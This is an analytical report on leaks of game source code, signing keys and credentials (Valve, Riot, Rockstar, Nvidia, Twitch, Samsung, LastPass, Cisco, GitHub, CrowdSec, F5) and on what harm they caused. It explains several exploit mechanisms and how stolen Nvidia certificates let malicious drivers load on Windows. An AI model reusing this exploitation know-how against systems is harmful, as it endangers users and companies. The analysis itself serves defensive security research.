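The leaked code was about two and a half years old. Valve said it appeared to be CS:GO engine code given to partners in late 2017 and first leaked in 2018, as Tack (2020) reported in *It's Probably Okay To Play Counter-Strike and Team Fortress 2 Right Now*. Tyler McVicker, who covers Valve online, told WePC that the few people who knew of the 2018 leak had contained it until 2020. Valve's description did not mention *Team Fortress 2*, and SlashGear's *CS:GO Source Code Leak Confirmed, Team Fortress 2 Code Still Unverified* treated that game's leak as unconfirmed.

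Players on Reddit soon reported that someone had found remote code execution flaws in the code. PC Gamer's *Team Fortress 2 and CS:GO source code leaks* reports that two community groups, Creators.TF and Red Sun Over Paradise, took their servers offline. A third group closed its servers indefinitely and advised people not to play any multiplayer Source game until Valve gave the all-clear (Idolon, *TF2Maps.net game server closure*).

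The evidence for an exploit consisted of screenshots and videos. Chris Boyd, an analyst at the security company Malwarebytes, told The Daily Swig that people could just as easily have faked them. Valve said it had reviewed the code and found no reason for players to be alarmed or avoid playing, though it recommended its official servers as the safest. TF2Maps.net then reopened. The community site teamwork.tf concluded that the reported exploit was fake, and nobody seems to have produced a working one since.

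Valve was probably right that the leak had changed little, but CS:GO was not safe. Researchers had already told the company about at least four ways to take over a player's computer, none of which it had yet fixed in that game. Three required a malicious server, so players could have avoided them by staying on official servers. That would not have protected them from the fourth, which used an invitation to play.

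### Where the flaws disclosed in 2021 came from

In April 2021, a year after the leak, a group of security researchers called Secret Club complained publicly that Valve was leaving serious Source flaws unpatched. Most of the evidence suggests that the flaws did not originate with the leak.

The invitation flaw was the oldest. A researcher, Florian, had reported it in June 2019, ten months before the leak, according to VICE's *Counter-Strike bug allows hackers to take over a PC*. Secret Club's *CVE-2021-30481* (2021) explains it. An invitation sent through Steam, Valve's game store, could contain commands that the game ran when it started. One command connected the game to the attacker's server, which sent back a ZIP file. The game subtracted a position given in the file from the file's length to decide how much to copy. If the position was far beyond the end of the file, the result wrapped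 around, and the game copied the whole file into a space meant for one byte. Florian estimated that the attack worked about 80% of the time.

He doesn't say how he found the flaw. The code quoted in his article includes the names of local variables, which a binary rarely contains, so he may have had some version of the source code. But he can't have found the flaw through the public leak of 2020.

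Neodyme's researchers reported three separate attacks on 1 March 2020, seven weeks before the leak. They had studied the binary with the help of a 2017 Mac version of the game, in which Valve had left the names of functions and data structures. They also used leaked source code, and they list leaks from 2003, 2007 and 2020. They found old code very helpful, even though Valve had since fixed many of its flaws.

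One of Neodyme's attacks combined four mistakes, including one in how the game downloaded files. The client rejected dangerous file types by checking the end of the name, but it then cut the download address to fit 256 characters. If a server sent a long enough name ending in ".dll.bsp", the cut removed the harmless ".bsp" and the client saved a program file. Neodyme found this by analysing download code that had changed little in years, so an old leak could well have revealed it. They found another of the four mistakes by luck, because their test server reported room for only one player. The client therefore treated it as the player's own computer and ran commands that it should have refused.

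Secret Club members reported two more flaws in January 2021, which together let an attacker take control of a player's computer. They had time to use the leaked code, but their *Counter-Strike Global Offsets* (2021) describes a different method. They decompiled the client, looked up the format of its messages on a public site, and built a program to intercept and alter the traffic. One flaw was that the client used a number from the server to pick an entry in a list of players without checking how long the list was. Nothing in their account suggests that they needed the leak, though they could have read it without admitting it.

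Cutillas and Jacotot's review is the best evidence of how useful the leaked code was. In 2021 they spent about 25 days on CS:GO with the 2017 source code, which they had downloaded from GitHub. By reading it they rediscovered 13 mistakes that let the game read or write outside the proper area of memory. They also found two promising buffer overflows, but Valve had already fixed both in the current binary, and the review produced no useful new flaw.

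The one flaw the researchers reported came from fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of malformed files to see which crash it. Two nights of this produced about a hundred distinct crashes, several of them caused by the same new flaw. The source code was more useful after that, because they found in it an easy way for a server to trigger the flaw in a client and techniques that would help turn the crash into an attack. They didn't finish a working exploit, but thought a motivated attacker could.

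*Offensive on the Source Engine network protocol part 1* (2025) describes a flaw that another researcher, mrnbayoh, found in 2022 by reverse-engineering how Source splits long messages into pieces. The client counted the pieces it received but did not check that they were all different. A server could send one piece twice and leave out another, and the client would treat whatever was already in that part of its memory as the missing piece. The server could then request the contents, which revealed where the game's code was in memory, defeating one of the protections that make modern exploits difficult.

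| Researchers | Told Valve | Method they describe | Fixed in CS:GO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florian | Jun 2019 | Not stated | Apr 2021 |
| Neodyme | Mar 2020 | Binary, debugging names, leaked code | Apr 2021 |
| Secret Club | Jan 2021 | Binary, published message formats | Apr 2021 |
| Cutillas and Jacotot | Jul 2022 | Fuzzing, then leaked code | No known patch |
| mrnbayoh | Nov 2022 | Binary | No known patch |

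Leaked code helped some of these researchers, but the leak of April 2020 did not lead to a wave of newly discovered flaws. Valve's delays were probably more dangerous than the leak. Neodyme waited almost 14 months for a fix, which came only after researchers had complained in public. During that time anyone else who found the same flaws could have used them, and according to VICE a second researcher did independently find Florian's.

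### Cheating after other thefts

*Half-Life 2* was unreleased when its code leaked in 2003, so there were no players to attack or cheat against. The code was also an early version of Source, which Valve used for many years afterwards. Neodyme's use of old leaks suggests that such code can help researchers long after a game's release, but nobody seems to have publicly traced an attack on players to the 2003 leak.

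In June 2021 intruders stole source code from Electronic Arts (EA), including the code for the football game *FIFA 21* and the company's Frostbite engine. EA said it did not expect any effect on its games. The company doesn't appear to have published figures on cheating before and after the theft, and there is no well-known case of an attack on players that used the code.

In January 2023 intruders used text messages to trick a Riot Games employee, then stole the source code for *League of Legends*, *Teamfight Tactics* and Packman, an old anti-cheat program. HKCERT's *Hackers auction alleged source code for League of Legends* reports that they demanded $10 million and later put code up for sale. Riot refused to pay. It warned that any exposure of source code could make new cheats more likely, but was confident that the intruders had not obtained players' personal data (Kerr, 2023).

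In April 2024, Riot anti-cheat developer mirageofpenguins reported in */dev* that as many as 1 in 15 *League of Legends* games in recent months had included a cheat program or a bot, and 1 in 5 in some regions. Packman was supposed to make the game's binary harder to analyse, but bypassing it had become little more than a training exercise. The developer said only that the theft had "potentially" made bypassing it easier.

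Riot then replaced Packman with Vanguard, a newer program whose code the thieves had wanted but apparently failed to get. In a later */dev* article, mirageofpenguins reported that Riot had banned more than 175,000 accounts since the change. The share of ranked games with a cheat program had fallen below 1% for the first time in nearly four years, and then to about 1 in 200. The share had therefore been at least 1% for more than two years before the theft. The theft may have made cheating worse, but Riot doesn't appear to have estimated by how much. Nor does it appear to have reported any attack on players' computers that used the stolen code.

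Riot's experience also qualifies Swire's argument that secrecy works well for surveillance, because acting on what surveillance finds can reveal how it works. The company hid traps in the game to detect cheats, but each worked only once, because cheaters studied the resulting bans until they found the trap. Riot now delays some bans so that the makers of cheats can't easily tell what gave them away.

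### Attacks on players

In January 2023, attackers used a flaw in the PC version of *Grand Theft Auto V* to take other players' in-game money, erase their progress and corrupt their accounts, according to PC Gamer's *GTA Online patch aims to fix exploit that let hackers steal money*. MITRE's *CVE-2023-24059* (2023), the official record of the flaw, says it also let attackers change files on a PC or achieve "partial remote code execution". The maker of a protective add-on predicted that the flaw could lead to full remote code execution. Rockstar Games released a patch on 1 February (GameSpot's *GTA Online For PC Receives Update To Fix Security Exploits*).

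The game's source code became public on Christmas Eve 2023, according to *GTA 5 Source Code Leaked After September Hack on Rockstar* (Truță, 2023), so the public leak can't have caused these attacks. But thieves had taken the code in September 2022, and Gfinity Esports' *The entire GTA V source code leaks online* says people had been sharing it privately since then. The attackers could have had it, though no one seems to have shown that they did.

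After the public leak, the fan site GTA BOOM expected more sophisticated cheats. Rockstar doesn't seem to have published figures showing whether they appeared, and no later attack on players' computers is known to be linked to the code.

Criminals have also infected players' computers directly. CyberCureMe's *Zero-Day Flaws in Counter-Strike 1.6 Exploited by Malicious Servers* describes an attacker called Belonard, who ran servers for this older game and used unpatched flaws in the client to install malware on the machines of players who connected. Nobody seems to have linked those flaws to leaked source code either.

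The kind of attack people feared in 2020 was therefore real, but there was no good evidence that the leak had made it more likely. Money may partly explain why cheats are so much more common than such attacks. A cheat maker can sell one program to many willing customers, whereas a thief has to lure players to a malicious server and then find something worth stealing.

Some attacks could easily have gone unnoticed, since a player with an infected computer may never suspect that a game was the cause. In April 2021 Secret Club's warnings led to reports, including PC Gamer's *Steam Invites and TF2 community servers may have been used to hijack*, that attackers might already have used the Source flaws, but no confirmed victims seem to have come forward. A worm, which spreads by itself from one machine to the next, would be much harder to miss. Florian thought the flaw he found could spread from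 friend to friend, and Secret Club's *Wormable remote code execution in Alien Swarm* (2020) described how an infection could pass between players and servers in another Source game. No such outbreak appears to have followed the 2020 leak.

### The leak of August 2026

A newer version of the CS:GO code, from March 2019, reportedly leaked in August 2026. Petryszyn (2026) writes in *Kod źródłowy CS:GO wyciekł do sieci. To może być prezent dla cheaterów* that the files look authentic and could help people who write cheats or look for exploits. Valve had replaced CS:GO with *Counter-Strike 2* in 2023, but the old game returned in spring 2026 with community servers. As many as 5,500 people were playing it at once when the code leaked. If Valve brought it back without further repairs, it may still contain the flaws that Cutillas and Jacotot, and mrnbayoh, have publicly described. An attacker could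 start from those descriptions instead of searching the leaked code.

Searching code for flaws has also become easier since 2020. In July 2026 Glenn Fiedler, who writes open-source networking code that many games use, had an Anthropic AI model review it. He had thought the ten-year-old code was completely secure, but the model found flaws that he worked through the night to fix (Takahashi, 2026, *Network expert Glenn Fiedler warns game programmers to fix game code vulnerabilities*). Anyone could have read that code for years, so secrecy had not been hiding the flaws. Someone with the 2019 CS:GO code could run the same kind of search and might find more than Cutillas and Jacotot did in 25 days.

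## Malware signed with certificates stolen from Nvidia

The extortion group Lapsus$ published two code-signing certificates, along with their private keys, that it had stolen from the chipmaker Nvidia in February 2022. Within days, other people's malware carried a genuine Nvidia signature. The link between leak and attack was much clearer here than with games, where it was rarely possible to tell whether an attack had anything to do with the leaked code.

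### How code signing works

To sign programs, a developer first creates two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. A company called a certificate authority checks the developer's identity and issues a certificate, which ties the developer's name to the public key. The signing software then computes a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and uses the private key to turn it into a signature. A customer's computer recomputes the hash and uses the public key to check it against the signature. Every signed program includes a copy of the certificate, so the certificate is public. The private keys were the valuable part of the leak because they let anyone who had them sign a file as Nvidia.

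Certificates usually last one to three years, but people keep using programs for much longer, so a developer can have a timestamp authority record when a program was signed. A timestamped signature stays valid after the certificate expires (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*). If someone steals the key, the certificate authority can cancel either the signatures made after a chosen date or every signature ever made with the certificate.

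The stolen certificates were most useful for signing drivers, the programs that let an operating system control hardware such as a graphics card. Many drivers run in the kernel, where a malicious one can hide itself or shut down antivirus software. Since Vista, 64-bit Windows has required kernel drivers to be signed. The kernel checks that the file hasn't changed since it was signed and that its certificate leads back to an authority Microsoft trusts.

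But the kernel has no network connection while the computer is starting, so it can't check whether the certificate authority has revoked the certificate. Gen Digital's *DirtyMoe* describes a test on 2021 versions of Windows in which researchers stored the revocation list on the computer in advance. After a restart, Windows still loaded a malicious driver whose certificate was on the list.

### What Lapsus$ published

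Nvidia became aware of the intrusion on 23 February, according to TechTarget's *Nvidia confirms breach proprietary data leaked online* (2022). Lapsus$ claimed to have taken 1 TB of data but had published only about 20 GB when HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* appeared. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's stolen data is being used to disguise malware as GPU drivers* says the leak included the credentials of 71,000 employees and the source code of DLSS, Nvidia's software for improving game graphics with AI. Nvidia confirmed that the intruder had taken employee credentials and proprietary information, but the statement quoted in Fox Business' *Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident* gave no figures.

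The group wanted Nvidia to remove the cryptocurrency mining limits from its RTX 30 graphics cards, according to Windows Central's *Leaked NVIDIA data is being used to bypass Windows security*. The group also gave Nvidia until 4 March to make its graphics drivers open source, according to ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022).

Both certificates had expired. ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* (2022) reports that one was valid from 2011 to 2014 and the other from 2015 to 2018, and that the first signed malware appeared one day after the leak. By 5 March, VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with dozens of antivirus programs, had at least two such files (Vumetric's *Leaked stolen Nvidia key can sign Windows malware* (2022)). MalwareBazaar, a public collection of malware, recorded its first such file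 on 7 March.

The signed files included Mimikatz, which extracts passwords from a computer's memory, and Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack-simulation tool that criminals also use. Others let an intruder control a computer remotely or mine cryptocurrency on it. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* reported that all the samples known at the time used the older certificate.

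These early uploads are weak evidence of attacks on real victims, because researchers also upload files and some people probably signed a well-known tool just to see whether it would work. Most antivirus programs also detected the malware despite the signature, since 46 of them flagged the remote-control program that PC Gamer describes.

### Why expired certificates still worked

Unlike the signing keys in the Windows XP leak, Nvidia's were still useful to attackers because of an exception for old hardware. In 2016 Microsoft began requiring developers to submit new kernel drivers to its own portal for signing. The rule did not apply to computers that had been upgraded from an earlier version of Windows, or to those running without Secure Boot, which checks software as the machine starts. Microsoft (2016) also exempted drivers whose certificate dated from before 29 July 2015. Both Nvidia certificates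 qualified, the newer one by two days, according to ThreatDown. Since the exception depended on the age of the certificate, it also covered a malicious driver written in 2022.

Nobody could get a genuine timestamp from 2014 for such a driver. Bill Demirkapi, a security researcher at Zoom, said Windows didn't need one for certificates issued before the cut-off, and thought this applied to both of Nvidia's. But Microsoft's rules from 2015, as quoted by OSR (2015), a company that specialises in Windows drivers, seem to be different for the newer certificate. If a certificate expired after 29 July 2015, a driver signed with it and without a timestamp would work only until the expiry date. The newer certificate would then have been useless for this purpose from 2018, which may be why the malware used the older one.

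Attackers can also forge the signing date. Cisco Talos' *Old certificate new signature* describes free tools that intercept a signing program's request for the current time and supply a date when the certificate was still valid. In 2023 Talos reported that attackers had deployed thousands of malicious drivers by exploiting the July 2015 exception. Some of the certificates circulating with these tools came from the 2015 leak at Hacking Team, an Italian surveillance company, so leaked keys can stay useful for at least eight years.

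Blocking the Nvidia certificates risked stopping older, genuine Nvidia drivers from loading. At first, Microsoft's head of operating system security told administrators how to write their own rules for which Nvidia drivers to allow, but this was little help to home users. By June the certificate authority had revoked at least one of the certificates, but the Gen Digital test suggests that revocation alone would not have stopped the kernel from loading a driver signed with it.

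Microsoft's own blocklist, distributed through Windows updates, does stop drivers. In December 2022, nine months after the leak, Microsoft blocked a group of malicious drivers that Sophos had reported, including one with an Nvidia signature (Brandt, 2023, *Microsoft Revokes Malicious Drivers in Patch Tuesday Culling*).

### Use by ransomware gangs

That driver belonged to a family connected with Cuba, a ransomware gang that encrypts victims' files and demands payment. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, had seen the gang use an Nvidia-signed driver in attacks from May 2022. An unsigned installer copied the driver onto a computer the gang had already broken into, then set it up as a Windows service. The driver searched the running programs for security products by name and shut them down so that they could not block the ransomware.

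Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* (2022) traced eleven versions of this driver on VirusTotal. Someone had uploaded the Nvidia-signed one on 20 September 2022. Three others had signatures from two Chinese companies, and the remaining seven from Microsoft, because the attackers had somehow got malicious drivers through its signing process. The failed attack that Sophos investigated used one of the Microsoft-signed versions.

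Scattered Spider, another criminal group, has also used stolen Nvidia certificates, according to MITRE's reference page *Subvert Trust Controls* (2020, last updated November 2026).

Nobody seems to have published a complete count of the signed malware. VirusTotal's *Deception at scale* (2022) charts samples from March to June 2022 and finds two waves. The first came from early adopters and faded as news of the leak spread, and the second from people who knew, or could have known, that the certificates had been revoked. MalwareBazaar had recorded 45 sightings by 19 March 2026, counting only programs compiled after 1 March 2022. It relies on submissions, so the true number is certainly higher. Still, the Nvidia certificates account for a tiny part of the wider problem of signed malware, since VirusTotal found more than a million suspicious signed files from 2021 and early 2022 alone.

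### What the signatures prove

These files can be linked to a leak with more certainty than almost any exploit. Producing a valid Nvidia signature requires Nvidia's private key, and the certificate in each file identifies the key used. Nvidia had no reason to sign Mimikatz or a ransomware gang's driver, so the signer must have had the stolen key. By contrast, only an anonymous post connected the 2004 bitmap attack to the leaked Windows code.

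The leak probably made the Cuba gang's attacks easier, but the gang would very likely have carried out most of them anyway. In February 2022 the security company Mandiant reported that the gang was already shutting down security products by abusing a vulnerable driver from the antivirus maker Avast. The Nvidia certificate let the gang use a driver of its own, and within a few months versions with Microsoft signatures were available too. Installing such a driver also requires administrator rights, so the gang had to break in some other way first.

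The evidence also concerns the stolen keys, not the source code. Nobody seems to have publicly linked an attack to a flaw found in Nvidia's leaked code. This fits the view that most of the harm comes from what companies store alongside their code, though misuse of a key is also easier to recognise than an attack that relied on leaked code.

### Which stolen keys can be cancelled

Other leaked keys were harder to replace than Nvidia's. In late 2022 Google disclosed that malware had been signed with the platform certificates of several Android phone makers, including Samsung and LG. A phone maker signs the core of its version of Android with this certificate, and an app signed with the same certificate can request the same broad privileges. Android phones don't check a central revocation list for these certificates, so the makers had to switch to new keys and send updates to their phones. This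 left out phones that no longer received updates.

MSI, a maker of computers and motherboards, was in a worse position after it lost a firmware signing key in 2023. Firmware starts before the operating system, so malware hidden there can survive a reinstallation of Windows. Schneier on Security's *Micro-Star International Signing Key Stolen* (2023) reports a researcher's warning that MSI had no automatic update process like those of Dell and HP, and therefore no comparable way to revoke keys. A thief would still have to get the malicious firmware onto people's machines. One way would be to hijack MSI's system for building software, but that takes considerable skill and perhaps some luck.

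Ordinary code-signing certificates are the easiest of these to revoke, yet authorities often fail to do it. Zhao and colleagues examined 11,797 certificates from public authorities that had signed malware and found that only 17.56% had been revoked. Another 3,789, which the researchers call "ghost certificates", could probably no longer be revoked. Windows requires an authority to sign its revocation notices with the same certificate it used to issue the developer's certificate, and in these cases the issuing certificate had expired or was no longer in service.

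Nvidia knew that its keys were public. In the cases Zhao and colleagues classed as stolen keys, VirusTotal first detected the malware an average of 66 days after it was signed. Owners also kept using most of the stolen certificates to sign harmless programs, which suggests that they hadn't noticed the theft. A thief who keeps a stolen key private can therefore expect to use it for longer than the people who downloaded Nvidia's keys could use those.

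Microsoft has since begun to close the exception that made the old certificates useful. From the April 2026 update, recent versions of Windows 11 and Windows Server by default no longer trust drivers signed under the old scheme, except for an approved list of reputable ones, according to Waxman's *Advancing Windows driver security* (2026). Before enforcing the rule, Windows 11 monitors which drivers load during 100 hours of use and at least three restarts. The count goes back to zero whenever a driver loads that the rule would block, according to Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy*. A computer that regularly uses an unapproved old driver may therefore never get the protection, and a malicious driver already on the machine could also keep the protection from turning on.

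## Passwords and internal knowledge in the Twitch, Samsung and Microsoft leaks

Attackers used Nvidia's stolen keys within days, while nobody seems to have exploited a flaw found in its leaked code. But few companies lose signing keys that Windows still accepts. More often, thieves who copy source code also get ordinary passwords and access tokens, plus documents explaining how the company's systems work and who runs them. The thefts from Twitch, Samsung, Microsoft and LastPass in 2021 and 2022 help show whether knowledge of a system does more harm than the credentials to get into it.

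### Twitch

On 6 October 2021 someone posted a 125 GB file on 4chan that appeared to contain nearly everything behind Twitch, Amazon's live-streaming service. Platformer's *A catastrophe at Twitch* lists the source code and its history, the apps, internal tools for Amazon's cloud, an unreleased competitor to Steam, and reports of payments to streamers. Varonis' *Lessons from the Twitch Data Leak* says the archives were made between 1 and 4 October, so the thief had the code for at least a day or two before it became public. Twitch blamed a change to a server's settings that let an outsider in.

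GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding secrets in code, searched the roughly 6,000 repositories. Its *Security threats from the Twitch leak* reported nearly 6,600 secrets in more than 1,100 of them. These included 194 keys for the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS), 69 for the messaging service Twilio and four for the payment company Stripe.

Nobody outside Twitch knows how many of these worked. GitGuardian normally checks a key by trying it, but did not do so here because that could have misled Twitch's investigators. It relied on clues instead. A key labelled as a test key was probably harmless, while one AWS key looked genuine because a programmer had saved it in a settings file on the day of the breach. The search also covered old versions of the code, so Twitch may have replaced many of the keys years earlier.

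GitGuardian objected to press reports that the leak was not a security risk. A single working key to the right database could have done a lot of damage, but nobody seems to have publicly traced a later attack to the leaked keys or code. One reason may be that Twitch learned of the leak almost as soon as the public did. A thief who had kept quiet would have had much longer to try the leaked keys. Twitch reset every streamer's stream key, the code that lets a program broadcast on a channel, according to Candid.Technology's *Twitch hacked 125GB data leak*.

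### Samsung and Microsoft

In early March 2022 Lapsus$, the group that had just stolen data from Nvidia, published 190 GB of data from Samsung. The data reportedly included the code that starts Galaxy phones, the methods for unlocking them by fingerprint or face, and programs for TrustZone, a protected area of the processor that handles sensitive tasks (ITPro, *Nvidia hackers leak 190GB of data allegedly stolen from Samsung*). Samsung confirmed that it had lost some Galaxy source code but said the breach did not involve customers' or employees' personal information, according to Vumetric's *Samsung Confirms Data Breach After Hackers Leak Galaxy Source Code* (2022).

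GitGuardian's *Samsung and Nvidia are the latest companies to involuntarily go open source* reports 6,695 secrets in the Samsung code. About three quarters were private keys, and 744 of those were encrypted, so a thief would need a password to use them. GitGuardian estimated that about 90% of the secrets were for Samsung's internal systems, which an outsider would have to reach first. The rest, just over 600, might give an outsider access to services such as AWS or GitHub. GitGuardian didn't test any of the secrets, and it seems to have judged which were internal mainly by their type.

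Nobody seems to have publicly linked any attack on Galaxy owners to this leak, even though it included code for some of the phones' strongest defences. Malware signed with a Samsung platform certificate was discovered later that year, but nobody seems to have connected the certificate to the Lapsus$ theft.

Lapsus$ published Microsoft's code later in March. CPO Magazine describes two releases, 9 GB covering 250 projects and then another 37 GB, with code for Bing, Bing Maps and Cortana. Microsoft said the group had taken over one account with limited access and had not reached customers' code or data. Its staff interrupted the theft after Lapsus$ boasted about it in public. There seems to be no published count of secrets in the code and no known attack that used it, which is at least consistent with Microsoft's claim that its security doesn't depend on keeping its code secret.

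Microsoft's description of Lapsus$'s usual methods is more informative than the leak itself. The group usually began with an ordinary employee's login, which it had bought or stolen. It then searched the victim's code repositories, internal documents and chat channels for credentials that gave it more access. It also studied the company's staff, teams and help desk. In some cases, a caller used this knowledge to impersonate an employee, answered security questions such as a mother's maiden name, and tried to persuade the help desk to reset a privileged account's password.

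In those calls, the attackers used internal knowledge to get credentials. The knowledge gave them no access by itself, and a help desk could have stopped them by requiring proof of identity that did not depend on facts about the employee. Still, a caller without that knowledge would have been much less likely to succeed.

### LastPass

LastPass keeps its customers' passwords in encrypted files called vaults. In August 2022 an intruder took over a developer's work laptop and copied 14 of the company's roughly 200 code repositories, along with documents about its development systems. The fullest account of what followed is the *Penalty Notice* (2025) from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator.

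LastPass kept a backup of its customer database in Amazon's cloud. Copying and reading it took three keys:

| Key | Where LastPass kept it | How the intruder got it |
|---|---|---|
| Backup key | In a code repository, in encrypted form | Copied with the code |
| Key to decrypt the backup key | In the work vaults of four senior engineers | From one engineer's vault |
| AWS access key | Outside the repositories | From the same vault |

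The stolen code therefore included one of the three keys, but in a form the thief could not yet use. On 12 August, a day after an alarm revealed the first intrusion, an intruder broke into the home computer of one of the four engineers through a known flaw in Plex, a media-streaming program. The intruder recorded the engineer's master password and used a stolen browser cookie to get past the second login check. The engineer had linked a personal vault to the work one, so the same password opened both.

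In a notice reproduced in *Update to LastPass incident* (Dissent, 2022), LastPass later said that source code and technical information from the first intrusion had helped the attacker target the second employee. LastPass doesn't seem to have said what led the attacker to this engineer. A repository's history usually records who made each change, so the code alone could have shown who worked on the backups. The ICO had no evidence confirming that the same person or group was behind both intrusions.

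The intruder needed the credentials, because knowledge of LastPass alone could not have decrypted the backup. But that knowledge may have contributed more than the encrypted key did. A senior engineer could probably read the repository that held the backup key, so an intruder who had started with the right engineer might have collected all three keys without the first theft. If so, the most useful thing the intruder got from the first theft was learning which few people to attack.

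That list would have been much less useful if the engineers had opened their work vaults only on company machines. The ICO fined LastPass about £1.2 million for letting staff use personal devices and link their vaults, not for losing its code.

LastPass also replaced the wrong keys. It cancelled the unencrypted secrets in the stolen code and replaced its AWS access keys between 16 and 18 August. It didn't replace the backup key because the key to decrypt it was stored elsewhere. But an intruder logged in to the engineer's vault on 19, 20 and 22 August and could take the new access keys from there. Copying of customer data began on 19 August and lasted more than a month.

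SecurityWeek quotes LastPass as saying that the intruder used the stolen information before the company finished its reset. According to the regulator, replacing the access keys sooner would not have been enough, because the intruder had access to where LastPass kept the replacements. Re-encrypting the backups with a new key would have made the stolen key useless.

The backup contained details of about 1.6 million UK customers and copies of their vaults. Website addresses in the vaults were readable, but the passwords were encrypted with a key derived from each customer's master password, which LastPass never had. This is how Kerckhoffs's principle is meant to work, because the thief had the design and the data but not the key.

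A thief with a copy of a vault can keep guessing its master password for years. When the vaults were stolen, LastPass by default put each master password through 100,100 rounds of hashing, which slows down every guess. It has since raised the default to 600,000, so each guess takes about six times as much computation, but this doesn't protect copies that were already stolen. The ICO said in November 2025 that it had seen no evidence of anyone reading the encrypted contents, but press reports have linked later cryptocurrency thefts to the stolen vaults, which would mean somebody had guessed some of the master passwords.

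### Stolen credentials at Cisco, GitHub and CrowdSec

In several of the largest thefts of 2026, attackers stole credentials first and then source code. A criminal group called TeamPCP tampered with tools that programmers trust, so that the tools stole passwords and tokens from the machine of anyone who ran them. The tools included security scanners, software packages and a code editor extension (Harpur, 2026, *How TeamPCP Turned Developer Tools Into a Route for Data Theft*).

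The campaign began in March with Trivy, a free program that checks software for known vulnerabilities. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) reports that thieves used credentials taken through Trivy to enter Cisco's development systems and copy more than 300 private repositories. Some of the repositories belonged to Cisco's customers, including banks and US government agencies. The thieves also took AWS keys and used them in Cisco's cloud accounts.

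The extortion group ShinyHunters then gave Cisco until about 3 April to pay. By 8 April nobody had published the data, and Cisco had not commented publicly on the demand, so its view of any further harm was unknown. Several groups had been active in Cisco's systems, which suggests that stolen credentials pass easily between groups. Hartman put TeamPCP's whole collection at more than 300 GB.

The thieves got into GitHub through a malicious version of Nx Console, an extension for the editor Visual Studio Code, published on 18 May. The extension stole access tokens from an employee's computer, and the thieves used them to copy the 3,800 internal repositories. Sophos' *GitHub internal repositories breached* (2026) reports an asking price of at least $50,000. That seems low if buyers expected the code to get them into the many companies that keep their own code on GitHub, though GitHub had replaced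 its most important secrets by then. GitHub said customers' repositories and accounts were unaffected, but it said this within days of the theft.

CrowdSec's code leaked through a similar attack on TanStack, a set of packages for building websites. One of CrowdSec's engineers had just left, and the company had kept his GitHub account open so he could finish some work. The attack had compromised his laptop, and on 22 May someone used a token from his account to copy about 170 private repositories (see The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026)). CrowdSec closed the account three days later for unrelated reasons and learned of the theft only when the code appeared on a forum in September. The TanStack attack also compromised devices belonging to Mistral and OpenAI employees.

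CrowdSec gave unusually specific reasons for expecting little harm. Its product depends on attack reports from a large network of users, which nobody can reproduce from the code. It had regularly audited the code of its web console, and the rest of the code works only with CrowdSec's own data and tools. The network argument applies to competitors rather than attackers, who don't need to run a rival service.

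The most sensitive design knowledge in the leak was about CrowdSec's blocklist, a shared list of internet addresses that its users refuse to accept traffic from. The code showed how many reports an address needs before it goes on the list. CrowdSec said that an attacker still couldn't get an innocent address blocked without tens of reports from trusted users on tens of separate networks, and that it often changes the thresholds anyway. The thresholds might be more useful to an attacker who wants to stay off the list by abandoning each address just before it collects enough reports, though changing them would help against that too.

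One of the company's data scientists went further in CrowdSec (2026), writing that the core work would have been much the same if all the code had been open from the start. The article also confirmed that the blocklists contain canaries, which are entries planted to reveal when another company copies the lists. A copier who knows this can look for the canaries, but CrowdSec can plant new ones.

CrowdSec first said that no client data had leaked, but the code included the email addresses of 83 users. The company also said that it had so far found no credentials that would let an intruder move further into its systems. The code did contain one working AWS key, but it could only send messages to one channel of a notification service. The Hacker News reports that someone tried this key on 17 August, a month before the code became public, but got no further. This is the only known attempt to use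 anything from the leak against the company.

### Sorting what has leaked

These cases suggest asking whether a leaked item works by itself, whether it saves an attacker time, and how fast the owner can change it. The times below are rough estimates.

| Leaked item | Works by itself? | Saves time? | Time to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working AWS key | Yes | A great deal | Hours |
| LastPass's encrypted backup key | No, needs two other keys | A little | Days or weeks, to re-encrypt the backups |
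| Names of the engineers who hold a key | No | A great deal | Weeks, to move the key somewhere safer |
| CrowdSec's blocklist thresholds | No | A little | Hours |
| Code that starts Samsung's phones | No | Yes, for a skilled attacker | Months or years |
| Copies of LastPass customers' vaults | No, needs the master password | Yes, guessing needs no further access | Never, though customers can change the passwords inside |

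An owner should first cancel any leaked secret that works by itself. A scanner's list of secrets is useful for this, though the number of secrets is a poor measure of danger. LastPass took this step and still lost its customers' data. A secret that doesn't work by itself may work in combination with something the attacker can get elsewhere, so the owner also has to work out what is missing and who has it. If four engineers have it, protecting their computers is as urgent as replacing the key.

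Leaked information that saves an attacker time but doesn't give them access matters most when it is slow to change. CrowdSec can alter a threshold in an afternoon, whereas Samsung can't redesign the phones it has already sold. The value of the Samsung code to an attacker also depends on how much they could have learned from the binary, so the difficulty of changing the phones is a reason for concern but doesn't prove harm.

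A stolen credential can be used from the moment of the theft until its owner cancels it, including any time before the owner knows it was stolen. *Pushed by Accident* (Krause, Klemmer and colleagues, 2023) describes a Toyota credential that a programmer put in a public repository in 2017 and that the company cancelled more than five years later. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), attackers stole GitHub tokens and published a malicious release in October 2026 because nobody had revoked a single key for LiteLLM, a tool that connects programs to AI models. CrowdSec could have cancelled its AWS key in minutes, but the thief had the code for almost four months before the company knew it needed to cancel the key.

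## The theft of F5's code and its list of unfixed flaws

Intruders stole F5's BIG-IP source code and its records of unfixed flaws. F5 could not revoke this information the way it could have revoked a stolen key. Five months after disclosing the theft, F5 warned that an attacker was taking over customers' devices through a flaw the company had patched on the day of the disclosure. Some security companies blame the theft for these attacks. They may be right, but nobody seems to have published evidence that would settle the question.

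### What BIG-IP devices do

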